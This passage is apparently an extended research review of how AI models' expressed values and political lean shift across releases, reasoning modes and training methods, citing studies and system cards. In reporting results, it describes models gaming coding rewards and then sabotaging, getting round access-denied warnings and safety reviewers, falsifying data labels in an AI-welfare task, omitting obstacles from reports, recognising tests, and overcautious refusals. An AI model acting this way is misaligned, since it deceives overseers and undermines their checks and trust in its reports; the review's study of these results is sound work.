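Li and Shirado also produced a similar drop without reasoning training. When they had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last of them included "ensure self-interest", so the steps may have influenced the answer. Even so, much of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 could come from reasoning before answering. The effect was much smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99 trials with extended thinking off and 93 with it on.

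Another problem with comparing V3 and R1 is that they differed in more than reasoning training. V3 had also been trained on reasoning data. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the text used to train their shared base model contained a significant volume of reasoning traces.

Open checkpoints let researchers examine individual training stages more closely. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* tested models on choices such as an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. The gamble is worth $4,000 on average, and reasoning models usually picked the option with the higher average, whichever came first in the prompt. Ordinary models were much less consistent. The same difference appeared between closely related models, including the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 7B.

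The final stage of OLMo's training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, had no systematic effect on these choices. The paper reports the same for DPO, and so tentatively attributes the change to SFT. However, its figures suggest an exception for DPO. When the prompt showed each gamble as a list of past payoffs, a fitted measure of how decisively the 7B Think model chose rose from 22 after SFT to the maximum allowed value of 1,000 after DPO.

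Even in the OLMo pair, both models were trained on reasoning. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, so it had learned from worked reasoning before further examples taught it to answer directly. The finished models also differ in whether they reason before choosing, so the gap between them can't be attributed to training alone.

### Side effects of rewards for code

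Rewarding a model for a technical task can change its unrelated behaviour if it learns to cheat. As Kaplan recounts, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model that had learned to game its rewards on real coding tasks then behaved badly on six other evaluations, including tests of sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A survey of the model's values could have missed the change, because such a survey also consists of chat questions. The result concerns cheating, and gives no reason to expect that learning to solve coding problems honestly would change a model's views on religion or politics.

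No published study appears to have given a broad values survey to a leading model just before and just after its reasoning training. The closest results are some evidence against a large effect. V3 and R1 took similar positions in Kirgis's moral survey, and OLMo 3 7B's final stage of training against a checker didn't reverse its political lean.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Researchers know much more about the second question, because many current models let users switch reasoning on and off. The weights stay the same, so training can't explain any difference in the values the model expresses.

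*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios in both an instant mode and a thinking mode. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboo violations and policy questions such as predictive policing. Each model answered each scenario three times per mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also named the ethical theory behind each answer, such as utilitarianism.

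| Model | Verdicts changed | Theory changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are noise. Madur reports that a model's three answers in one mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. If a model gives a particular verdict with probability p, its three answers disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). The chance that two separate majority votes come out differently is

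$$2m(1-m), \qquad m = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

which is never more than two-thirds of the first probability. Seven scenarios with mixed answers would thus go with at most about five changed verdicts by chance. The changes for DeepSeek and Qwen are probably real in part, GPT-5.5's is close to the limit, and a single changed verdict for Claude or Gemini is no evidence of any effect.

Claude's result is also a weak test of reasoning, since Claude reasoned for only 33 tokens on average, about a sentence or two. Google's interface didn't let Madur switch Gemini's reasoning off completely, so its two modes were minimal and low reasoning.

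Reasoning didn't make the five models consistently more utilitarian. DeepSeek named utilitarianism for 43% of its answers in instant mode and 48% in thinking mode, and GPT-5.5 for 30% and 34%. Both increases are within the margin of error, and the other three models hardly changed. When they answered without reasoning first, all five models approved of pulling the lever in the standard trolley problem.

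In the 21 scenarios where at least one model had dissented in instant mode, Madur found that the models agreed slightly more when they reasoned. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But Madur picked these scenarios because the models had disagreed in instant mode, and some of that disagreement was presumably due to chance. A second run in instant mode might also have produced more agreement.

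Reasoning seems to have a clearer effect on how steady a model's answers are. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass test to four sizes of Qwen 3, varying the instructions, answer formats and assigned political roles. They compared how widely each model's position varied with the prompt in thinking and non-thinking mode. On the social axis, the spread was smaller with thinking in all 24 comparisons, and typically a little over half as large. On the economic axis, it was smaller in 16 of the 24. The models' positions also shifted when they had to write out their reasoning before choosing an option, but this changed the whole procedure, not just the amount of thought.

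Refusals also depend on the reasoning setting. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests requests that could shift power from one party to another, ran eight models without reasoning and at two levels of reasoning effort. The odds of a refusal fell to 0.31 times their no-reasoning value at the first level and 0.21 times at the second. A model that refused half of the requests without reasoning would refuse about 24% at the first level and 17% at the second. On a values survey, a drop of that size could reveal many positions that the model had declined to state, and a researcher might mistake them for new ones.

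More reasoning doesn't consistently shift a model's answers in one direction. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested models at each of their effort settings on dilemmas where protecting a particular subject competes with the physical consequences of an action. Several models prioritized protecting the subject less often at higher effort, but this didn't hold for every model or every increase in effort. Researchers therefore can't use the effect at one setting to predict the effect at others.

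### How reasoning can mask a change in training

These experiments compare the two modes of a finished model. Further training may affect the two modes differently, as it did in a Qwen model that Kaplan trained on a dataset in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful. Kaplan took 6,000 medical questions with correct answers and replaced a growing share of the answers with subtly harmful ones, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. Kaplan then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, on these mixtures. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each copy turned down resources or powers it didn't need, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

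| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of the training data, but the same model's behavior shifted steadily with that share when reasoning was off. After training on data with 75% harmful answers, it also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions without reasoning, compared with 2% with reasoning. Measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, so the training had clearly changed the model even where its reasoned answers looked normal.

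Very little reasoning was enough to produce the difference. In a follow-up test, the 75% version was 21 points below the correct-advice version with no reasoning, but only 5 points below it after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before it was finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots had a smaller and less certain effect: the gap was 15 points with the dots and 23 without them.

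Kaplan considers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's earlier safety training override the new habit. Finally, reasoning raised every version's score, to 97% for the copy trained on correct advice, leaving less room for differences near the top of the scale. This can't explain a 30-point gap by itself. The effect of the dots fits the first explanation best, while the much larger effect of real reasoning favours the second.

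Kaplan also checked how often the model reached a bad conclusion in its reasoning but gave an acceptable answer, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had often seen. This happened in fewer than 2% of replies. In the version trained only on harmful advice, when the reasoning and answer disagreed, the reasoning was usually fine and the answer was bad.

If the first explanation is right, ordinary post-training on direct answers might also shift the opinions a model gives without reasoning, but not the ones it gives after reasoning. Nobody has shown this yet. Repeating the fine-tuning with reasoning included in the examples would test the explanation directly, which Kaplan proposes but didn't do.

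### Comparing releases tested at different settings

Suppose a researcher tests an old release with reasoning off and a new one with reasoning on. Writing Y for the measured score, the difference is

$$Y_{\text{new,on}} - Y_{\text{old,off}} = (Y_{\text{new,on}} - Y_{\text{old,on}}) + (Y_{\text{old,on}} - Y_{\text{old,off}})$$

The first bracket compares the two releases at the same reasoning setting. The second measures the effect of turning on reasoning in the old release, which would appear even if the two releases were identical.

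Kaplan's figures show how misleading the total can be. In the table, the unmodified Qwen stands in for the old release and the version trained on 75% harmful advice for the new one. Each row gives the share of aligned answers on the same questions about resources and power. The second row is calculated from the differences Kaplan reports.

| Version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.8% | 95.6% |
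| Trained on 75% harmful advice | 57.4% | 95.4% |

Comparing the unmodified version without reasoning to the harmful version with reasoning would show an improvement of 12.6 points. Swapping the reasoning settings would show a decline of 38.2 points. When both versions use the same setting, the decline is 25.4 points without reasoning and 0.2 points with it, and the smaller decline is well within the noise. These last two figures are both correct, but they describe different conditions of use, so a report that gives only one of them is incomplete.

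Researchers should therefore test both releases at both settings where the developer allows it. Some models, such as R1, don't offer the choice, and Madur had to use Gemini 3 Flash because Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't have the minimal setting. In those cases, a comparison at the default settings still describes what most users will notice, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning before answering.

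A study should report the number of reasoning tokens along with the name of the reasoning setting, because models on similar settings can reason by very different amounts. Madur chose a light reasoning setting for every model, and the average amount of reasoning still varied eightyfold. A developer could also change how much a model reasons at "low" or "medium" from one release to the next. The study should also repeat the null test at each setting, since answers given without reasoning may vary more.

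The reasoning setting that matters most depends on who is using the model. Kaplan points out that businesses often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. A new release could then answer differently in the developer's own app than in a company's customer service chat, even though both run the same weights.

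## How much of the shift is intended?

When reasoning training changes a model's values, the change is mostly accidental. In other training, developers change values on purpose. They decide which traits a model should show, write them down and reward answers that fit. Some of the difference between two releases is therefore deliberate, though training can also produce a different change from the one the developer intended.

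### Training from a written document

Anthropic's main statement of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude is a long document called its constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it plays a crucial role in training and that all other guidance should be consistent with it. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. In an earlier version of the method, which Anthropic outlined in 2024, Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about its values, then gave several answers to each and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings.

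OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public list of principles for its models' behaviour. OpenAI uses a training method called deliberative alignment to teach a model to consider the written principles while it reasons.

The constitution doesn't specify which side Claude should take on abortion or immigration. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political subjects, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions, though businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults. Askell and colleagues want Claude to stay open-minded about ethics more broadly and not adopt a fixed theory, and they admit that this aim isn't fully neutral between philosophical positions.

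Anthropic's constitution for Claude has also changed. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the 2026 version never uses the term "human rights". Several of the newer version's standards, such as privacy and equal treatment, overlap with those rights, but it leaves out others, including freedom of religion. Later Claude models therefore had a somewhat different target, but whether this changed any of their answers is unknown.

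### An open version of character training

Neither company has published its full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built an open version in *Open Character Training* (2025) and tried it on three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). They wrote eleven constitutions, each a list of about ten first-person statements. One describes a humorous assistant, another a loving assistant that cares for all living beings, and another a saboteur.

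Training then has two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers prompts in character, while the small model answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. DPO trains the small model to prefer the in-character answers to its own. Every pair differs in the chosen trait, and Bhatia and colleagues had found that DPO can shift values substantially with such one-sided data.

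In the second stage, the small model writes 10,000 self-descriptions, such as a biography covering its beliefs and values, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tune it on these texts.

To measure the result without asking the models to describe themselves, the researchers gave a model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then inferred the choice from the answer. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

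One constitution can apparently give quite different models similar characters, so a developer that keeps its constitution might keep some values steady even when it changes the base model. But all three students also learned from the same teacher's answers, which could explain part of the convergence. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity.

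The second stage made the new character more stable. In one test, the original model answered a user's first message, and the trained model answered the follow-up "Tell me more". The test measured how well a classifier could recognise the trained character from the second answer. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for Llama after the first stage alone and 0.95 after both. For Qwen, it rose from 0.66 to 0.86.

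The training mostly changed how the models answered. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. In a comparison of releases, Anthropic's axis from warmth to rigour is more likely to detect this kind of shift than a survey of stances. The training also changed many traits that the constitutions don't mention. Each constitution describes only desired traits, in ten sentences, but the models also became less likely to choose opposing traits.

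### How closely the result follows the text

Some documents work much better than others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on four constitutions with different ethical outlooks. Let Δᵢⱼ be the change, after training on constitution i, in how often the model agrees with outlook j. The effect specific to the constitution is

$$V_i = \Delta_{ii} - \operatorname*{mean}_{j \neq i} \Delta_{ij}$$

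which is the shift towards the constitution's own outlook minus the average shift towards the others. With narrow training data, on either harassment or illegal acts, V was 37.5 percentage points for a constitution based on duties and 33.9 for one based on consequences. It was only 3.7 for one based on subordination and 3.4 for one based on virtue. The last two may have changed the models too, but hardly in the direction of their own text.

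How a document presents its values probably matters too. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that its best results came from teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better or from richer descriptions of its character. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) similarly recommends describing who the model is instead of giving it rules for particular situations. In that study, a Gemma model needed more than about 2 million tokens of character training to improve. A developer could therefore add a trait to its document, train on it briefly and see no change.

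Earlier and later training also affect the values a model expresses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that a model learned the preferences stated in its constitution, such as one for American companies, but that later reinforcement learning often eroded them. The researchers designed that reinforcement learning to work against the constitution, so ordinary training may erode the preferences less. Still, a developer's published text is only a rough guide to the values its next model will express.

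### Why refusals can look like moderation

Safety tuning often teaches a model to decline a sensitive question or to present both sides without choosing one. If a survey scores such answers at the midpoint, the model appears to move to the centre.

Suppose positions run from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Let a be the share of answers that take a position and m their average, so that the overall score is s = a × m. The change in score between two releases then splits exactly into two parts:

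$$\Delta s = \bar{a}\,\Delta m + \bar{m}\,\Delta a$$

The bars mark averages over the two releases. The first part comes from a change in the positions taken, and the second from a change in how often the model takes one. In an invented example, the old release takes a position in 80% of its answers and the new one in 20%, and those positions average −0.5 in both releases. The score moves from −0.40 to −0.10, three-quarters of the way to the centre. The first part is zero, so the whole movement of 0.30 comes from an increase in refusals and balanced answers.

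The developer may well have intended this, since many developers want a model that declines to give political opinions. Users do get fewer opinions from the new release, but it would be wrong to call it more moderate, because it is just as left-leaning when it answers. The split is also imperfect, because m will change if the new release declines mainly the questions on which the old one was most left-leaning, even if its other answers stay the same.

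The same effect can work in reverse when a model starts to refuse less. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) observed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests and that later Claude models did so much less.

### Training for even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Phan and colleagues describe OpenAI's test as scoring single answers for five kinds of bias. Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposing sides of a dispute. A model scores well if it helps both sides with acceptable requests and declines both when a request isn't acceptable.

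Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test on several 2026 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. The small Qwen3-14B matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's 82%, but its helpfulness consistency in their own test was 51.6%, compared with DeepSeek's 78.8%. Equal treatment on Anthropic's test is therefore weak evidence of how much help either side gets.

Training a model with a single reward may not make it fair. A model rewarded only for balanced language can hedge everything, and one rewarded only for helpfulness can adopt whatever slant the user asks for. Phan and colleagues combined the two rewards in Political Consistency Training, a method they released in May 2026.

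They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on about 500 prompts for each goal. For the prompts about balance, they first had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on every topic. It then judged where each new answer fell between these two anchors, with the highest reward for the middle. The reward for an answer y was

$$r(y) = r_{\text{balance}}(y) \times r_{\text{help}}(y)$$

Because the two parts of the reward are multiplied, an evasive answer gets little reward even if its wording is perfectly balanced, and a broken one gets none. If the parts were added, both answers could still receive the full reward for balance. GPT-5.5, which was not used in the training, assigned the before-and-after consistency scores below.

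| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% |

Anthropic's even-handedness prompt made Claude Opus 4.7 more balanced but less helpful, whereas this training improved both. This result is good evidence that a developer can deliberately make a model treat political sides more equally, and with fairly few resources.

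The model also changed in ways the rewards didn't cover. In forced choices between outcomes for different groups of people, the original Qwen valued the lives of every non-white group in the test well below those of white people. After training, the values were much closer to equal. The effect on the model's own policy preferences is less clear. Phan and colleagues write that these became more centrist, but in their chart's caption they describe the trained model as staying in the same range as before, so the change was probably modest.

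"Balanced" here means halfway between two answers that Gemini wrote. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if one answer is more extreme than the other, the trained model leans toward that side. They also point out that the midpoint may not be the position most people would agree on.

### Political and legal pressure

Governments can influence which values developers aim for. A US executive order of July 2025 against "woke AI" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. This gives companies that want government contracts a reason to train for neutrality. Other customers may also want neutral models, so the order's effect is hard to isolate.

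Some changes come from the company's owner. In July 2025, xAI openly added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. It removed the instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

Chinese developers must follow content rules that cover some political topics. Ozerov (2026) asked 25 models hundreds of open-ended questions about China in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI. Scores ranged from −1 (least favourable to the Chinese government's positions) to +1 (most favourable). Chinese models tended to score higher, but the rules hadn't made them all answer alike. When asked whether China violates human rights, one of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, said yes and listed documented abuses.

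The lean appeared mainly in the models' answers rather than in refusals. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and more often endorsed official positions. The lean was stronger in Chinese than in English and generally weaker when a system prompt placed the model at a company in the United States. It also seemed weaker when Chinese models worked as coding agents. Developers outside China have fine-tuned Qwen models to remove the lean, with some success, though it occasionally reappears.

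How refusals are scored could change the result considerably. Ozerov always scores mixed answers as zero, but readers can count refusals as zero or as pro-China, or leave them out. For example, a model might refuse 40% of the questions and give critical answers to 30%, pro-China answers to 20% and mixed answers to 10%. It would score −0.10 with refusals at zero, −0.17 without them and +0.30 with each refusal counted as +1. All three choices are defensible. Refusing to discuss a massacre is hardly neutral, but a model may also refuse because it declines political questions in general.

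### Shifts that developers did not choose

Anthropic concluded in a July 2026 study that Claude's expressed values "vary in ways we didn't deliberately choose", both between models and between languages. It considers character training a likely contributor to the differences between models, so deliberate training can cause shifts that nobody intended.

The constitution suggests how this might happen. Askell and colleagues write that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the user might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

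Ordinary training can also weaken values that developers tried to teach. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examines models that had learned compassionate values at an earlier stage. On 30 English questions from one test, they scored 60.2% before post-training, 35.7% after fine-tuning on general helpfulness data, and 65.2% after fine-tuning on code. A second test had the same pattern in English (58.0%, 46.4% and 71.9%). On a multilingual version, however, the two fine-tuned models scored almost the same (52.3% and 51.2%), so the damage from helpfulness data isn't general. Training for other virtues can have political side effects too. Phan and colleagues cite work by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful made them lean further left.

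Even perfect training on a written document would leave some cases unsettled, because the document's principles can conflict. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios that set two values against each other. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). In one scenario, an internet company considers charging poor rural communities less than rich cities, which favours social equity over business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

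At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000, the models diverged much more, with some supporting a value that others opposed. These totals are less striking because twelve models make 66 possible pairs, any of which could differ, and the four companies don't train on the same document.

Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. All five broke it in the same scenario 5 to 13 times as often when the study's twelve models disagreed strongly. Many of these scenarios involved principles that contradict each other. For example, when a user asks for risky information that has a legitimate research use, refusing fails to assume good intentions, but answering could break a safety rule. Zhang and colleagues thought the models' choices in such cases looked arbitrary rather than intentional or consistent.

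Other scenarios involved rules that were merely unclear. Three judge models checked whether answers complied with the Model Spec. Their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If half of the answers comply, a kappa of 0.42 means that two judges agree on 71% of answers, compared with 50% by chance. A developer that has a model grade training answers against written rules could therefore shift the next release's values just by changing the grader.

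The stress test is limited because its list of values came from Claude's conversations and Claude models did most of the judging. Zhang and colleagues also caution that pretraining data and other parts of training may contribute to the differences, so gaps in the rules aren't the only possible cause.

Models also differ in how consistently they settle these conflicts. Tim, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, used about 44,000 of the questions to rank each model's values. On questions not used to make the rankings, they correctly predicted 88.1% of Grok 4's choices but only 62.4% of o4-mini's, compared with 50% for guessing. Grok 4 seems to have fairly fixed priorities, whether or not xAI chose them. o4-mini's choices depend much more on the details of the question, or on chance, so a change between releases would be harder to describe as a new set of priorities.

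### Can outsiders tell which shifts are intended?

The evidence for intended change is strongest for a model's broad manner, which includes how warm it is, how readily it refuses and whether it argues both sides equally well. Developers write these aims down, and the experiments with small models confirm that training can achieve them. The case for unintended change is stronger for positions on particular issues. The constitution sets few of these positions, and Liu and colleagues showed that a slight imbalance in the training data can produce a clear but unplanned lean. Chinese political topics are an exception, since the law gives developers a reason to control specific answers.

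No published study measures how much of the shift between two commercial releases was intended. Documents in which a developer describes how its models should behave help a little. Amanda Askell, a lead author of the constitution, told Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, that without such a document people can't always tell whether the developer intended a bad behaviour or made a mistake.

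Claude Opus 4.7 is more cautious than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's constitution can be read as either opposing or supporting that change. Askell and colleagues say they don't want Claude to be helpful in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way", and they treat overcaution as a real problem. By that standard, the shift looks like a mistake. But they also want Claude to be honest about its uncertainty and to care about users' long-term wellbeing, which could justify more warnings and more criticism of a user's work. Anthropic's own study doesn't establish which reading is right.

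## Do developers track and disclose these shifts?

Outsiders can't judge whether a shift was intended unless the developer measures it and publishes the result. OpenAI and Anthropic now compare each new model with earlier ones in detail, but mostly on safety. They have also published a few measures of political bias and expressed values, usually outside the reports that accompany a release.

### What the system cards compare

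A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and behaviour at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on refusals, health advice, factual errors, deception and many other topics. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model misbehaved on some of the alignment tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning, such as an "access denied" error | 64 | 19 |
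| Tried to get round a safety reviewer that had blocked a command | 5 | 0 |
| Caused harm in simulated office work | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135 | 0.063 |

Each of these tests has an intended answer. OpenAI wants its models to respect a warning, so 19% is better than 64%. OpenAI has no such target for how important God is or how many immigrants a country should admit. Two releases could get perfect scores in the table and still give different answers to all ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map.

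Refusal tests come a little closer to measuring values. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. That alone could change its results on a values survey. But the card's sections on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment include no values survey or measure of political lean.

One result in the card may nevertheless show a change in priorities. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave the models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare. The models may have falsified data to protect other models, and Sol may have put this goal ahead of honesty far more often. The card presents the result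 as a test of deception and doesn't discuss values.

OpenAI explains Astra's better alignment only in broad terms. It credits changes ranging from what went into the pretraining data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning, and says it taught the model the Model Spec through many varied examples. It doesn't link any specific change to a specific result.

Anthropic's cards follow a similar pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. They showed misaligned behaviour about as often as Claude Opus 4.8, and their answers on "bias and integrity" were similar to those of earlier Claude models.

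The card's section on model welfare comes closer to covering expressed values. Mythos 5 preferred creative and narrative tasks more strongly than Opus 4.8 did, and it was somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helpfulness to the user ahead of its own circumstances. Anthropic does compare these priorities between releases, and they show in a model's answers. But they concern what the model would rather do, and reveal little about what it tells people about religion or politics.

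The later cards continue these comparisons. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed safety results compared with Mythos 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the model welfare assessment of the next pair. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the November models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work.

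Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reported how results on automated tests of content safety, tone and unjustified refusals had changed since Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The published prompts let readers check one possible cause of a shift. DeepSeek's papers on R1 and V4 describe the training data and stages in some detail. Readers can identify many possible causes from these descriptions, but can't tell from them how far the models' values moved.

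### Can readers compare scores across cards?

Reading the cards in sequence doesn't give a reliable history, even for the tests they share. In its card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI explains that it keeps changing its models after release, and that scores for older models come from recent snapshots. Suppose model A comes first, then B, then C. One card compares A with B, and the next compares C with B′, the later version of B. The total change is

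$$C - A = (C - B') + (B' - B) + (B - A)$$

Neither card's comparison includes the middle term, which is the change in B while it was in use. OpenAI also changes its graders and test questions over time, and it warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards generally can't be compared directly with the new ones.

Scores can also be misleading within a single card. In a comparison with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI marked a score of 0.868 on hateful content as a false alarm because the grader had flagged translations of offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow. For Astra, OpenAI corrected its results on a health benchmark nineteen days after release because it had set up the test incorrectly. Outsiders could hardly have found either error, and a published values score could contain similar ones.

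The reasoning setting used in testing also varies. OpenAI ran its safety tests for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most people use those. Several of the alignment tests for Astra used maximum effort instead. Either choice is reasonable, but the results apply to different groups of users.

### Political tests outside the cards

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* comes much closer to measuring value shifts. Its test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written with different political slants, and scores the answers on five kinds of bias. These include stating personal opinions, covering one side better than the other and escalating a user's charged language. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models, both with and without extended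 thinking.

A relative figure like this is hard to interpret alone, because a fall from 0.50 to 0.35 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.07 are both 30%. Like Phan and colleagues' consistency scores, the total doesn't show which side a model favours. A single test of GPT-5 is also weak evidence about its successors, since the later OpenAI releases in that series all had lower consistency scores.

Anthropic published the most recent results from its political even-handedness test on 14 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each scored 99%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, reports that the pages it checked did not state the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run.

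The site then tried 36 mirror-image pairs of its own. A judge model from another developer rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a score of 36 is consistent with a true rate from about 90% to 100%, and a score of 34 with a rate from about 82% to 98%. The result is broadly reassuring, but it can't confirm a figure as precise as 99%, and the two tests have different designs.

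A score of 99% also makes the test less useful for tracking future releases, because the test can still show a decline but almost no improvement.

### Anthropic's proposal to profile values

In its July 2026 study of three Claude models, Anthropic wrote that it could build value profiles into its evaluations and run them before and after a model's release to catch unexpected shifts. It also suggested checking whether certain profiles go together with problem behaviour, such as departures from Claude's constitution. To find causes, it could adjust the character training or the system prompt and see whether the profile changes as expected.

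This was a list of possibilities, not a promise. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the 5.5 models. The safety evaluations listed in its September card cover its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. These are established test areas, not value profiles. It isn't clear that Anthropic has made value profiling a routine part of its releases.

The July method needs real conversations, but developers might be able to use it before release by replaying past ones, as OpenAI did with coding tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each write a new final turn, leaving the earlier turns unchanged. A monitor checking for misbehaviour then raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra.

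Anthropic could replay ordinary conversations in the same way and label the values in the two sets of answers. Both models would respond to the same people, which would remove a weakness of the July study, where users had chosen their own model. It wouldn't need a huge sample either. To detect a shift of d standard deviations on one axis four times out of five, a developer needs roughly

$$n = 2 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

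independent conversations per model. The shift of 0.33 from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would need about 144, and a shift of 0.1 about 1,570. Covering twenty languages would multiply these numbers, but the total would still be smaller than OpenAI's coding sample.

Replay may understate the shift, because the earlier turns come from an older model and a new model may continue in the same manner. Starting from users' opening messages avoids this but loses everything that develops later in a conversation.

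Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In Apollo's tests at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples, so Apollo gave little weight to the low rates of misbehaviour it saw. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, the figure was 9.6%, still well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. A questionnaire about religion and politics is even easier to recognise as a test than a simulated office, which is a good reason to repeat any profile on real conversations after release, as Anthropic proposed.

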